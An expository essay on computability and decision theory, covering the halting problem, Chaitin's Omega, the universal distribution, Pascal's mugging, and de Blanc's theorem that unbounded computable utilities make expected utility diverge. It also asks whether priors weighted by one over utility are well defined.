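# Computable priors and the halting problem: when a prior proportional to one over utility is well defined

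## Background: programs that may never halt and numbers that can only be approximated

An agent that maximises expected utility weighs each hypothesis about the world by its probability and by the utility the agent would gain if it were true. If utility has no upper limit, a very improbable hypothesis can still determine the agent's choice if the utility is high enough. One remedy is to make probability shrink as utility grows, for example by giving the nth hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^-n / u(n), where u(n) is the agent's utility under that hypothesis. These weights are easy to calculate when the outcomes are listed explicitly. But when the hypotheses are computer programs, some run forever without producing an outcome. For those, u(n) and the weight are undefined, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs to exclude them. Whether an agent can still have such a prior, and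 how closely it could know its own probabilities, depends on a few results from computability theory, which studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

### Priors and expected utility

A prior is an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. The probabilities must sum to one. It is often easier to start from weights with some other finite sum and divide each of them by that sum, the normalising constant. A utility function gives every outcome a real number. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, combines the two and tells the agent to choose the action with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. If P(n) is the probability of hypothesis n, and φ_n(k) is the outcome of action k according to that hypothesis, the sum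 is

EU(k) = Σ_n P(n) · u(φ_n(k)).

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An action that yields utility 10 under the likely hypothesis and 1 under the unlikely one has an expected utility of 9.1. An action that yields 1 under the likely hypothesis and 1,000 under the unlikely one has a much higher expected utility, 100.9, although it is the worse choice nine times out of ten. With infinitely many hypotheses, the sum that defines expected utility may have no finite value. The encyclopedia lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory.

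### A numbered list of programs

A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can number all programs by going through the strings in order of length and skipping those that break the rules of the programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) does this for Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. This gives a list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, …, where φ_n is the function that the nth program computes. An algorithm can recover a program's text from its number, and a single program, the universal machine T, can run program n on input k for any n and k. Python, Lisp and Conway's Game of Life can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can, so the choice of language doesn't change which functions appear on the list. Each function appears infinitely often, because we can always add idle instructions to a program.

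Such a program becomes a hypothesis program when its input stands for an action and its output for the outcome, but it may never produce an output. A partial function may have no value on some inputs because its program never halts on them, while a total function has a value on every input. "Add one to k" is total. It can be hard to tell whether a function is total, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024) show in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* with a close relative of the following program. Given k, the program searches for a pair of primes larger than k that differ by two, and returns the first pair it finds. If there are infinitely many such pairs, which they note is an open question, the function is total. If there are only finitely many, then for large k the program tests bigger and bigger numbers forever without getting stuck in a loop, and an observer would see nothing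 wrong with it.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any n and k, whether φ_n(k) halts, and no algorithm solves it.

Suppose that H is an algorithm of this kind. We can then build a program q that takes a number n and runs H to find out whether program n halts on input n. If H returns "yes", q enters an endless loop; if H returns "no", q stops and returns 0. Since q is a program, it has a number on the list, say d. When q runs on input d, it halts exactly when H returns "no" for program d on input d. Since program d is q itself, H gives the wrong answer about whether q halts on d, so no such algorithm exists.

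Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the term "halting problem" nor the proof. Stephen Kleene gave the proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think qualified credit to Turing is fair, because he proved a nearly identical result about whether a program ever prints a given symbol.

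If φ_n(k) halts, running the program will eventually show it. An algorithm can even list every pair (n, k) for which φ_n(k) halts, using a method called dovetailing. It runs the first pair for one step, then the first two pairs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, listing each pair when it halts. This way, a pair that never halts doesn't hold up the others. But no algorithm can list all the pairs that never halt. If one could, we could settle any halting question by generating both lists until the pair appeared on one of them.

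### No list of the total programs

An agent might hope to avoid the difficulty by admitting only total programs as hypotheses. They certainly exist as a set, but no algorithm can print a list that contains all of them and nothing else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the standard diagonal argument. Suppose that an algorithm did print such a list, and let L_j be the jth program on it. Define a new function by

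g(j) = L_j(j) + 1.

We can compute g(j) by running the listing algorithm until its jth entry appears, running that entry on j, and adding one. Every L_j is total, so each step finishes, and g is a total function with a program that computes it. That program must be on the list, say at position m. Then g(m) = L_m(m) because L_m computes g, but g(m) = L_m(m) + 1 by definition, which is a contradiction.

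The same argument does not rule out a list of all programs. Define g(j) = φ_j(j) + 1 and let m be the number of a program that computes g. Then φ_m(m) = φ_m(m) + 1, which can hold only if φ_m(m) has no value, as partial functions permit. Program m therefore never halts on input m, and a complete list must include such programs.

Deciding whether a program is total is harder than deciding whether it halts on a given input. A single halting computation shows that φ_n(k) has a value, but φ_n is total only if this holds for every one of the infinitely many k. Turing's central result in 1936 concerned a problem of the same form, whether a program that prints digits will go on printing them forever. Hamkins and Nenu show that this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, so even a device that could settle every halting question would not decide it.

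An algorithm can list some smaller sets of total programs, such as all polynomials with whole-number coefficients or all programs whose form guarantees that they stop within a stated number of steps. The diagonal function g for such a list is total but is not in the list.

### Three grades of computability

Probabilities are real numbers, and an algorithm can output only finitely many digits of most of them. The usefulness of this approximation depends on how strong a guarantee we have of its accuracy.

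A real number is computable when an algorithm can approximate it to any requested accuracy. In the modern definition, as Hamkins and Nenu give it, the algorithm produces a sequence of fractions whose nth member lies within 1/2^n of the number. Turing originally required the algorithm to produce the digits themselves, which makes addition difficult. When adding 0.222… and 0.777…, a program that has read only finitely many digits of each cannot be sure of even the first digit of the answer, since a later carry might turn 0.999… into 1.000…. Approximating within error bounds avoids this problem. For example, the sum of 2^-n / n over all n ≥ 1 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. The terms after the Nth add up to less than 2^-N, so an algorithm can calculate how many terms it needs for a given accuracy. A real-valued function is computable when one algorithm can approximate its value at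 every input to any requested accuracy.

Lower semicomputability is a weaker condition than computability. A number or function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm produces approximations that never decrease and that converge to the true value, but the algorithm need not bound the remaining error. For example, let h(n, k) be 1 if φ_n(k) halts and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can start with the guess 0, run the program, and raise the guess to 1 if the program halts. This guess is eventually correct for every n and k, so h is lower semicomputable. But h is not computable, because approximating it to within 1/4 would solve the halting problem.

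Approximating a number from below gives no upper bound on it. If a second algorithm approximated the same number from above, running both until their values were close enough would compute the number to any desired precision. For a list of weights, knowing the total also provides upper bounds. Suppose that an algorithm approximates each weight from below and that the weights sum to exactly one. The lower bounds will eventually add up to more than 1 − ε. No weight can then exceed its current lower bound by more than ε, because the total would exceed one. A lower semicomputable assignment of probabilities that sums to exactly one is therefore computable.

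A number or function is limit computable if some algorithm produces guesses that eventually converge to it, though they may go up as well as down along the way. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point. Its current answer will be close to the truth if it has run long enough, but nothing shows when it has. Consider a function of two programs that equals 1 if the first program halts and the second does not, and 0 otherwise. The guess starts at 0, may rise to 1 when the first program halts, and may have to drop back to 0 when the second one does. Estimates of a quotient can also move both ways. If lower bounds on the numerator run 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 while lower bounds on the denominator run 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, the estimated quotient goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and back to 0.5, although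 neither bound ever decreased. As Sterkenburg observes, approximation from below at least guarantees that each value is no worse than the last, and limit computability lacks even that guarantee. Leike and Hutter describe limit computability as the highest level that an ordinary machine can still approach.

### Chaitin's Ω

The best-known number that an algorithm can approximate from below but not compute is the halting probability Ω, which Gregory Chaitin introduced in 1975. Its definition requires self-delimiting programs. T reads such a program one bit at a time, and the bits alone must determine where the program ends, without a blank or other end marker. Therefore, no halting program is the beginning of a longer halting program.

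Requiring that no halting program extends another keeps the total weight of halting programs finite. A program p of length |p| has weight 2^-|p|, the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. It corresponds to an interval of length 2^-|p| between 0 and 1, containing the numbers whose binary digits begin with p. If no halting program extends another, these intervals do not overlap, so their lengths sum to at most one. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to one. Without the restriction, the total could be infinite, because there are 2^n strings of length n, and if all of them counted as programs, the strings of each length would have a total weight of one.

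Ω is the total weight of the self-delimiting programs that halt:

Ω = Σ 2^-|p|, over all p for which T(p) halts.

Ω is the probability that the machine T halts when coin tosses supply its program. Since at least one program never halts, Ω is less than one. Lower bounds on Ω are easy to generate by dovetailing all programs and adding 2^-|p| to a running sum whenever a program p halts.

Anyone who knew the digits of Ω could determine which programs halt. Suppose, for example, that Ω began 0.101 in binary, so that it lay between 5/8 and 6/8. The running sum of the dovetailing procedure would eventually reach 5/8. Any program of three bits or fewer that had not halted by then never would, because halting would add at least 1/8 and bring the sum to at least 6/8, which is more than Ω. Bédard proves that, in general, the first n binary digits of Ω determine which programs of length at most n halt,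 although there are 2^(n+1) − 1 bit strings of those lengths. An algorithm that computed Ω would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. Even with the digits, this method would be slow. According to Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, the time until the first N digits of the running sum are correct grows faster than any computable function of N.

The reverse inference is weaker, because knowing which programs of up to N bits halt may not fix even one digit of Ω. As *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* explains, longer programs can still halt and cause a carry into the early digits. Even so, in *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu determined the first 64 binary digits exactly for one particular universal machine by analysing its programs of up to 84 bits and using mathematical proofs. But no single method can keep producing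 correct digits forever.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal distribution

The weight 2^-n in the opening example depends only on a hypothesis's place on the list. A less arbitrary choice gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can describe. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string or number x is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes T print x and halt. Replacing T with another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x.

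K is not computable. If an algorithm could compute it, a program could use that algorithm to go through x = 1, 2, 3, … until it found one with K(x) > B, and then print that x. The program would consist of c bits of fixed instructions and the number B, which takes about 2 log B + 1 bits to write in self-delimiting form (logarithms are to base 2). If c is 1,000 and B is 1,100, the program would be about 1,021 bits long, yet it would print a number that no program of 1,100 bits or fewer can print. An algorithm can still approximate K(x) from above, by dovetailing all programs and keeping the shortest one found so far that prints x. This is equivalent to approximating 2^-K(x) from below.

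The universal distribution m(x) counts every program for x and not only the shortest:

m(x) = Σ 2^-|p|, over all p for which T(p) prints x and halts.

m(x) is the probability that T prints x when coin tosses supply its program. Like Ω, it is lower semicomputable. Summing m(x) over all x counts each halting program exactly once, so the total is Ω. This is less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the program never halts. An assignment like this, whose parts may sum to less than the whole, is called a semimeasure. Related universal priors assign probabilities to the beginnings of infinite sequences instead of to finished outputs.

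Bédard proves two facts about m, the coding theorem and dominance. The coding theorem states that m(x) lies between 2^-K(x) and a constant times 2^-K(x), so the shortest program for x contributes at least a fixed fraction of m(x). Dominance means that for every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ there is a positive constant c such that m(x) ≥ c · μ(x) for all x. To prove dominance, note that any such μ is the output distribution of some self-delimiting machine V that runs on coin tosses, and that T can imitate V after reading a fixed prefix r. Every program q for V then becomes a program rq for T with 2^-|r| times the weight, so m(x) is at least 2^-|r| · μ(x).

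Because of dominance, m gives relatively high probability to very large numbers that have short descriptions. One example is a tower of k twos, 2^2^…^2, which already has 19,729 decimal digits when k = 5. A program can print it from a fixed set of instructions and the number k, which takes about 2 log k bits plus a constant, so m gives it a probability of at least some constant divided by k². The weight 2^-n would give the same number a probability too small to write out as a decimal. Under m, the promised utility can therefore grow as fast as the tower while its probability falls no faster than about 1/k², and the sum that defines expected utility diverges.

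## Why probability would be made to shrink as utility grows

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) turned this mismatch between fast-growing utility and slowly shrinking probability into a thought experiment. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, yet a very short program can compute it.

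The stranger is almost certainly lying, but an agent whose prior depends only on program length can't make the probability of the threat small enough to ignore. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by as many zeros as would fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3. Even if the agent doesn't find the stranger credible, the probability of the deaths may be higher by some δ if it refuses than if it pays. Refusing then adds δ · 3↑↑↑↑3 expected deaths, which outweighs everything else the agent cares about unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, and nothing guarantees that they are.

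Every quantity in this story is finite. In Bostrom's dialogue version, *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are strictly finite and then leaves with Pascal's wallet. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* therefore treats the problem as separate from Pascal's wager and the known paradoxes of infinity. A single threat has an enormous but finite expected utility. The sum becomes infinite when the agent considers all such threats together, with five arrows, six arrows and so on, because each adds more than the one before.

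Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses for the time and memory their programs need, which the usual formal versions of Occam's razor ignore. That would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation. Another idea was to give a hypothesis a lower probability the more people are at stake in it. Robin Hanson said people had already been talking about this in an October 2007 comment on the post, quoted in the reference article *Pascal's mugging*. He thought it might be more promising to assume that outcomes with many people at stake have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to bring about. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) could find no better candidate for a prior than one that penalises large impacts as well as complexity.

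A second penalty may not be necessary, because a harsher penalty on complexity might be enough.

### Why a harsher penalty on complexity does not help

Take a computable utility function u that has no upper limit and, for simplicity, only whole-number values. For each n, let x_n be the first outcome, in some fixed order, with u(x_n) ≥ n². A program can find x_n by calculating the utility of one outcome after another. It needs c bits of fixed instructions and the number n. To write n in self-delimiting form, we can first state how many binary digits it has, which takes about 2 log log n bits, and then give the digits themselves, which takes about log n. Absorbing the rounding into c, we get

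K(x_n) ≤ log n + 2 log log n + c.

Since m(x_n) is at least 2^-K(x_n), the contribution of x_n to expected utility is

m(x_n) · u(x_n) ≥ 2^-c · n² / (n (log n)²) = 2^-c · n / (log n)².

The terms m(x)u(x) grow without limit as n increases, so their sum over all outcomes is infinite. A large constant c only delays the growth. If c is 1,000 and n is 2^1020, the program has about 2,040 bits and the outcome has a utility of at least 2^2040, so its term is at least about 1.

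Now suppose that the prior penalises complexity much more severely. Let w be any computable function with positive, decreasing values, and suppose that an outcome of complexity K has a probability of at least w(K). The value w(K) could be 2^-K or the reciprocal of a tower of K twos. This time, let x_n be the first outcome with u(x_n) ≥ n / w(n). The program that finds it still consists of fixed instructions and the number n, so for large n it has fewer than n bits. The probability of x_n is then at least w(n), and its contribution to expected utility is at least

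w(n) · n / w(n) = n.

A harsher penalty on complexity doesn't help as long as an algorithm can calculate the penalty, because the description of x_n can refer to the penalty and specify a utility large enough to outweigh it.

### De Blanc's theorem of 2007

A more general result covers priors that don't depend on complexity. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, models the environment as a function h from natural numbers to natural numbers that maps each action to its outcome. The agent has tried a finite set I of actions and knows their outcomes. It is considering an action k that it has not tried.

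One of the theorem's three premises is that the hypotheses include every total computable function that agrees with the data, meaning every f with f(i) = h(i) for all i in I. The agent may also consider other hypotheses, even uncomputable ones.

The computable lower bound condition concerns the probabilities. There must be a total computable function λ with

0 < λ(n) ≤ P(φ_n)

whenever φ_n is total and agrees with the data. For all other programs, λ(n) must still have some rational value, but it doesn't matter which. The prior P does not have to be computable. An algorithm only needs to find some positive number below each of these probabilities, and λ(n) could be 2^-n or something vastly smaller. Any prior that gives every program a positive, lower semicomputable weight satisfies the condition, because we can run the approximation from below until it first becomes positive and use that value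 as λ(n).

Finally, there must be an unbounded computable function v with |v(x)| ≤ |u(x)| for every outcome x. If u is computable and unbounded, v can be u.

Under these premises, the series that defines the expected utility of k,

EU(k) = Σ_f P(f) · u(f(k)),

does not converge. By contrast, if |u| never exceeds some number M, the series always converges, to a value between −M and M. De Blanc concludes that, for such an agent, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

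When u is positive, failure to converge means EU(k) is infinite. Every untried action then has the same infinite expected utility, while each action in I has the finite utility of its known outcome. The agent would prefer any untried action to any it had tried, but would have no way to choose among the untried ones.

### The proof

The proof constructs hypotheses whose utility grows faster than any computable lower bound on their probability shrinks. Let B(j) be the largest value of φ_n(k) among the programs n ≤ j that halt on input k, or 0 if none halt. De Blanc compares B to the Busy Beaver numbers, which also grow too fast for any algorithm to compute.

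For every total computable function f, B(j) is greater than f(j) for infinitely many j. Suppose instead that B exceeds some such f at only finitely many points. Then adding a large enough constant to f gives a computable function F with F(j) > B(j) for all j. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 lets us write a program that uses its own number, p, in its calculations and returns F(p) on every input. By the definition of B, B(p) ≥ φ_p(k) = F(p), which contradicts F(p) > B(p).

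The next step turns programs with large outputs into hypotheses with large utilities. For each n, let G(n) be the number of a program that works as follows:

- If its input is in I, it returns the known outcome h(i) from a stored table.
- On any other input, it runs program n on k, waits for the result, and then returns the first y for which |v(y)| is at least as large as that result.

If φ_n(k) halts, a suitable y exists because v is unbounded, so program G(n) is total. It also agrees with the data, so the agent must consider it as a hypothesis. If φ_n(k) does not halt, program G(n) runs forever on every input outside I. G is computable in either case, because writing the program's text doesn't require running it.

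Let q(j) be a whole number at least as large as 1/λ(G(n)) for every n ≤ j with λ(G(n)) > 0. Since λ and G are total and computable, we can choose q to be computable too. Then B(j) > q(j) for infinitely many j. For any such j, let n ≤ j be a program that attains the maximum, so that φ_n(k) = B(j). The hypothesis φ_G(n) has a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so its term in the series is at least B(j)/q(j) > 1 in absolute value. Because B(j) grows without limit, infinitely many different hypotheses have such terms. The series therefore cannot converge, whatever the order of its terms.

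This version repairs two slips in the published proof. De Blanc writes that φ_G(n) is an admissible hypothesis for every n, but this is true only when φ_n(k) halts. He also divides by λ(G(n)) for every n, although his premises make λ positive only for admissible hypotheses. Leaving values where λ(G(n)) is not positive out of q solves both problems, and an algorithm can do this because it can tell whether a rational number is positive.

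A shorter proof uses only the recursion theorem. For each n, the theorem gives a program with number e that returns the known outcomes on I and, on any other input, computes λ(e), the lower bound on its own probability. If λ(e) is zero or negative, the program returns 0; otherwise it returns the first y with |v(y)| ≥ n/λ(e). The program always halts and agrees with the data, so λ(e) is positive. Its term in the series is therefore at least λ(e) · n/λ(e) = n in absolute value. Since n was arbitrary, the terms are unbounded.

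The proof relies on an algorithm λ that calculates a lower bound on the probability of every hypothesis. A hypothesis can include this algorithm and use it to specify an outcome good enough to make up for the hypothesis's own improbability. This requires λ to be total. If λ(e) could be undefined, the program might wait forever for its value. It would then not be an admissible hypothesis, and the premises would not constrain its probability. An agent could therefore avoid the theorem with a prior whose lower bounds become available only once a hypothesis program has halted. It is less clear whether wanting such a prior is reasonable. The ordinary weights 2^-n already provide a lower bound for "the first outcome better than the result of program n" before anyone knows whether program n has a result, although one might object that it's strange to demand one that early.

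### Goetz's attempted counterexample

Phil Goetz tried to refute the theorem with an explicit example. His hypotheses are the functions

f_i(k) = (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i for i = 1, 2, 3, …,

with probabilities 3/4^i, which sum to one. The utility of an outcome is the outcome itself, so utility is unbounded. But f_i(k) is never more than 2^i, and therefore

EU(k) ≤ Σ_i (3/4^i) · 2^i = 3 · Σ_i 1/2^i = 3.

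The arithmetic is right. The action k = 1 has an expected utility of 1, k = 2 has 1.8, and the values approach 3 as k increases. (Most of these outcomes are fractions, whereas the theorem is about natural numbers, but we could number the fractions, so this is not the real problem.)

The example fails because Goetz chose the set of hypotheses himself, and the theorem leaves only the data open to choice. He argued that his set was one of the cases the theorem covers, and that a counterexample may use any such case. But once the agent has tried certain actions and seen their outcomes, the premises require it to include every total computable function that fits the data.

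Suppose the true function is f_4 and the agent has tried actions 1 and 2, with outcomes 1 and 5.0625. The hypothesis f_4 fits these data and predicts about 9.38 for action 3. Another total computable function gives the same outcomes for actions 1 and 2 but a tower of a million threes for action 3. The agent must give a positive probability to this function and to every other computable continuation of the table, because they all fit the data equally well. No finite set of data reduces the admissible hypotheses to Goetz's family. Goetz accepted this objection when another participant in the discussion raised it.

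Part of the dispute was about what it means to list the hypotheses. The set of total computable functions that fit the data is countable, so a numbering of them exists, but no algorithm can produce one, by the same diagonal argument that shows none can list all total programs. Goetz took countability to mean that he could number the functions as he liked. The computable lower bound condition instead refers to the programs' numbers in a list that also contains the programs that never halt.

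Goetz's family shows that the premise about hypotheses is necessary. An agent that gave no probability to any hypothesis outside the family would have an unbounded utility function and finite expected utilities. It would also be unable to learn that a hypothesis outside the family was true.

### Repeated actions and percepts

In the 2007 model, the agent evaluates one action at a time. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment indefinitely. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and receives a percept, which may depend on all its actions so far. A hypothesis program therefore takes a string of actions and returns the next percept. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history, so a policy and an environment together produce an infinite sequence of percepts. Utility is a function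 of that whole sequence.

The premises about hypotheses and probabilities stay almost the same. Every total computable environment must have a positive probability, and a total computable function must give a positive lower bound on that probability. The premise about utility has to change because no algorithm can read an infinite sequence to the end. De Blanc calls a utility function computably unbounded from above if there is an algorithm that, given certain finite beginnings of a sequence, returns a lower bound on the utility that holds however the sequence continues. These bounds must include arbitrarily large numbers. The algorithm may run forever on other beginnings.

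Suppose utility is the number of 1s before the first 0, and is 0 if no 0 comes. After the percepts 1, 1, 1, 0, a utility of 3 is certain, and a longer run of 1s followed by a 0 guarantees more, so this function is computably unbounded from above. The condition must hold for the sequences still possible given what the agent has seen. Once the agent receives the first 0, the utility is fixed and the theorem no longer applies.

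If utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If utility is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or −∞. If both conditions hold, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The proof follows the earlier one. For any given amount of utility, dovetailing over all finite beginnings finds one that guarantees at least that much. G converts a program that outputs a large number into an environment that reproduces the agent's past percepts, continues with a beginning that guarantees utility of at least that number, and then repeats one fixed percept forever. These percepts do not depend on the agent's actions, so the same environments make the expected utility of every policy diverge.

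More evidence doesn't solve the problem either. Observation eliminates some environments with enormous utilities, but infinitely many remain that assigned a probability of one to the percepts the agent has received. By Bayes' rule, each one's new probability is its prior probability divided by the total probability of the data, so it can't go down, and the lower bounds on the prior probabilities still hold.

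### De Blanc's four ways out

De Blanc suggests four ways of avoiding the conclusion. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which guarantees convergence under any prior. If utility never exceeds M in absolute value, a hypothesis with a probability below 1/M contributes less than 1 to the sum. However, the agent becomes almost indifferent between outcomes near the bound, even if one involves vastly more lives than the other. Utility is also bounded in some later work. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, to any continuous utility function on histories with finitely many possible actions and percepts. A continuous function on infinite histories of this kind is always bounded.

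One could also drop the assumption that utility depends only on percepts. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in his paper, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The 2009 theorem does not apply without this assumption, and he leaves open whether a similar argument would apply.

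I doubt that this offers much protection.

The 2007 proof works whatever the hypothesis programs output, so the series still diverges if they output descriptions of whole worlds from which an algorithm can calculate utility. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, gives an example in which utility is proportional to the number of long, happy lives in the universe, whether or not the agent ever perceives them. For each m, one hypothesis is a program that contains all of the agent's past observations and then simulates one such life m↑↑↑m times. The program needs a very large but fixed number of bits C, plus about log m bits to specify m, so its prior probability is roughly (2^-C)/m. The number of lives grows far faster than m, so the sum of probability times utility over all m diverges.

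Another way to avoid the problem is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, as in Goetz's family. Such a set must leave out some total computable functions that fit the data, and the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses must still shrink fast enough to offset the utilities.

The last option is an uncomputable utility function. As an example, de Blanc proposes using a percept sequence's Kolmogorov complexity K, here the length of the shortest program that generates it, as its utility. He states that this utility is unbounded but gives every policy a finite expected utility. The theorem does not rule this out, because no unbounded computable function v stays below K, for the same reason that K is not computable.

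Whether the expected utility is finite depends on the prior. It is finite for the prior that de Blanc uses as his example, in which the ith program has a weight proportional to 2^-i if it is total. Given a computable policy, we can generate the percepts of environment i from the number i and a fixed set of instructions, so their complexity is at most about log i + 2 log log i + c. For the millionth program, this is about 29 + c, while the weight is 2^-1,000,000. The sum

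Σ_i 2^-i · (log i + 2 log log i + c)

converges easily, with the terms for small i adjusted where the logarithms are undefined.

For a prior that gives each outcome x the weight 2^-K(x), the claim is false. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that the sum of 2^-K(x) · K(x) over all x diverges. Suppose that it converged to some number below d. Then K(x) · 2^-K(x) / d would be a semimeasure. It would also be lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can approximate K(x) from above, and t · 2^-t never increases as t rises through the whole numbers from 1. The weights 2^-K(x) dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so for some constant a and all x,

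K(x) · 2^-K(x) / d ≤ a · 2^-K(x).

This would mean that K(x) ≤ ad for every x, but K(x) has no upper limit. Tadaki's theorem also implies that expected utility would be infinite even if utility grew much more slowly, as the whole-number part of log K(x).

Some other uncomputable utility functions have a finite expectation under m. For each i ≥ 1, there are 4^i strings of length 2i but fewer than 4^i programs shorter than 2i bits, so some string x_i of that length has complexity at least 2i. By the coding theorem, m(x_i) is at most a constant times 4^-i. Let u(x_i) = 2^i, and let every other outcome have utility 1. This utility function is unbounded, but the strings x_i together contribute at most a constant times Σ 2^-i to the expectation, and the other outcomes contribute at most 1. There is no obvious reason to have such preferences, and an agent with them could not in general compute the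 utility of an outcome.

All four suggestions keep the computable lower bound condition. An agent could instead drop that condition by making the probability of each hypothesis depend on the utility it yields, while keeping its unbounded, computable utility function and all of its hypotheses. Someone in the discussion of Goetz's example proposed this, with weights of 2^-n divided by the utility of the nth possibility.

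## Dividing by utility when outcomes are listed directly

Goetz correctly objected that these weights need not sum to one, but normalising them solves the problem whenever their total is finite. It is harder to tell whether the agent can calculate the resulting probabilities. In the easiest case, halting plays no part. Let the outcomes be the numbers 0, 1, 2, … themselves, so no program is needed to produce them. Let u be a total computable function whose values are at least 1, so an algorithm can find the utility of any outcome.

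Some proposals to divide by utility omit the factor 2^-n. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a prior in which the probability of a scenario is inversely proportional to the size of the effect our action would have. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* also argues for a proportional penalty. If probability falls more slowly than the promised reward rises, the mugger can raise the offer until the agent accepts. If it falls faster, the agent may accept 2,000 offers at a penny each but refuse a single offer at $20, although the same total is at stake. The second half of this argument is weak, because someone can reasonably believe that a stranger will keep small promises but not a large one. Both texts describe the weights 1/u(n), which behave very differently from 2^-n / u(n).

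### The weights 1/u(n)

The sum of the weights may be infinite. If u(n) = n + 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and each later group twice as long as the last, so the sum grows without limit and there is no normalising constant. Cutting the list short makes the sum finite but doesn't help much, because the probability of outcome 0 falls towards zero as the list gets longer. With a million outcomes, it is about 0.07. The sum is also infinite whenever infinitely many outcomes have the same utility. For example, if utility is the number of happy lives and infinitely many possible worlds contain exactly ten, each of those worlds has a weight of 1/10.

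No algorithm can tell in general whether the weights 1/u(n) have a finite sum. Given any program p, let u(n) be 2^n if p has not halted within n steps, and n + 1 if it has. We can compute u(n) for every n by running p for n steps. If p never halts, the weights sum to 2. If p halts, all but finitely many of the weights are 1/(n + 1), so the sum is infinite. An algorithm that could tell whether the sum is finite would therefore solve the halting problem.

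Even a finite total may be impossible to compute. Let q_0, q_1, q_2, … be the halting self-delimiting programs in the order in which dovetailing finds them, and let

u(n) = 2^|q_n|.

There are infinitely many halting programs, so the search always finds the next one, and u is total and computable. But the sum of 1/u(n) is the sum of 2^-|p| over all halting programs p, which is Ω. The prior is therefore

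P(n) = 2^-|q_n| / Ω.

These probabilities are positive and sum to one, so the prior is well defined. None of them can be computed to arbitrary accuracy, because computing P(n) for even one n would give Ω, which equals 2^-|q_n| / P(n). The ratios between them are easy to compute, since P(m)/P(n) is exactly 2^(|q_n| − |q_m|), so the agent can still work out that one outcome is, for example, eight times as probable as another.

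The agent can still have a good estimate of Ω. Calude and Chaitin's *What Is . . . a Halting Probability?* gives the first 40 binary digits of Ω for one natural choice of programming language, for which Ω is about 0.06275412. Another language would give another value, and therefore another utility function. With these digits, the agent would know each P(n) to about ten significant figures. The shortest program that prints the first N binary digits of Ω has at least N bits, minus a constant, so an agent would need nearly a million bits of built-in information to know a million digits.

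With a related utility function, the extra digits take much less information to find. We number all programs that take no input 1, 2, 3, …, and let u(n) be 2^e, where e is the number of the nth program the search finds to halt. The sum of 1/u(n) is a number that Calude and Chaitin call H, whose eth binary digit is 1 if program e halts and 0 if it doesn't. H is also uncomputable, but we can find its first million digits if we know how many of the first million programs halt, which takes about 20 bits to write down. We run them all until that many have halted, and then we know the rest never will.

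Both utility functions are artificial, and many ordinary ones cause no such trouble. If u(n) = (n + 1)², the weights sum to π²/6, which is computable, and outcome 0 has a probability of about 0.61. Expected utility is infinite all the same. If Z is the normalising constant, each outcome contributes

P(n) · u(n) = (1 / (Z · u(n))) · u(n) = 1/Z,

and infinitely many equal contributions have an infinite sum. This happens with every u for which Z is finite.

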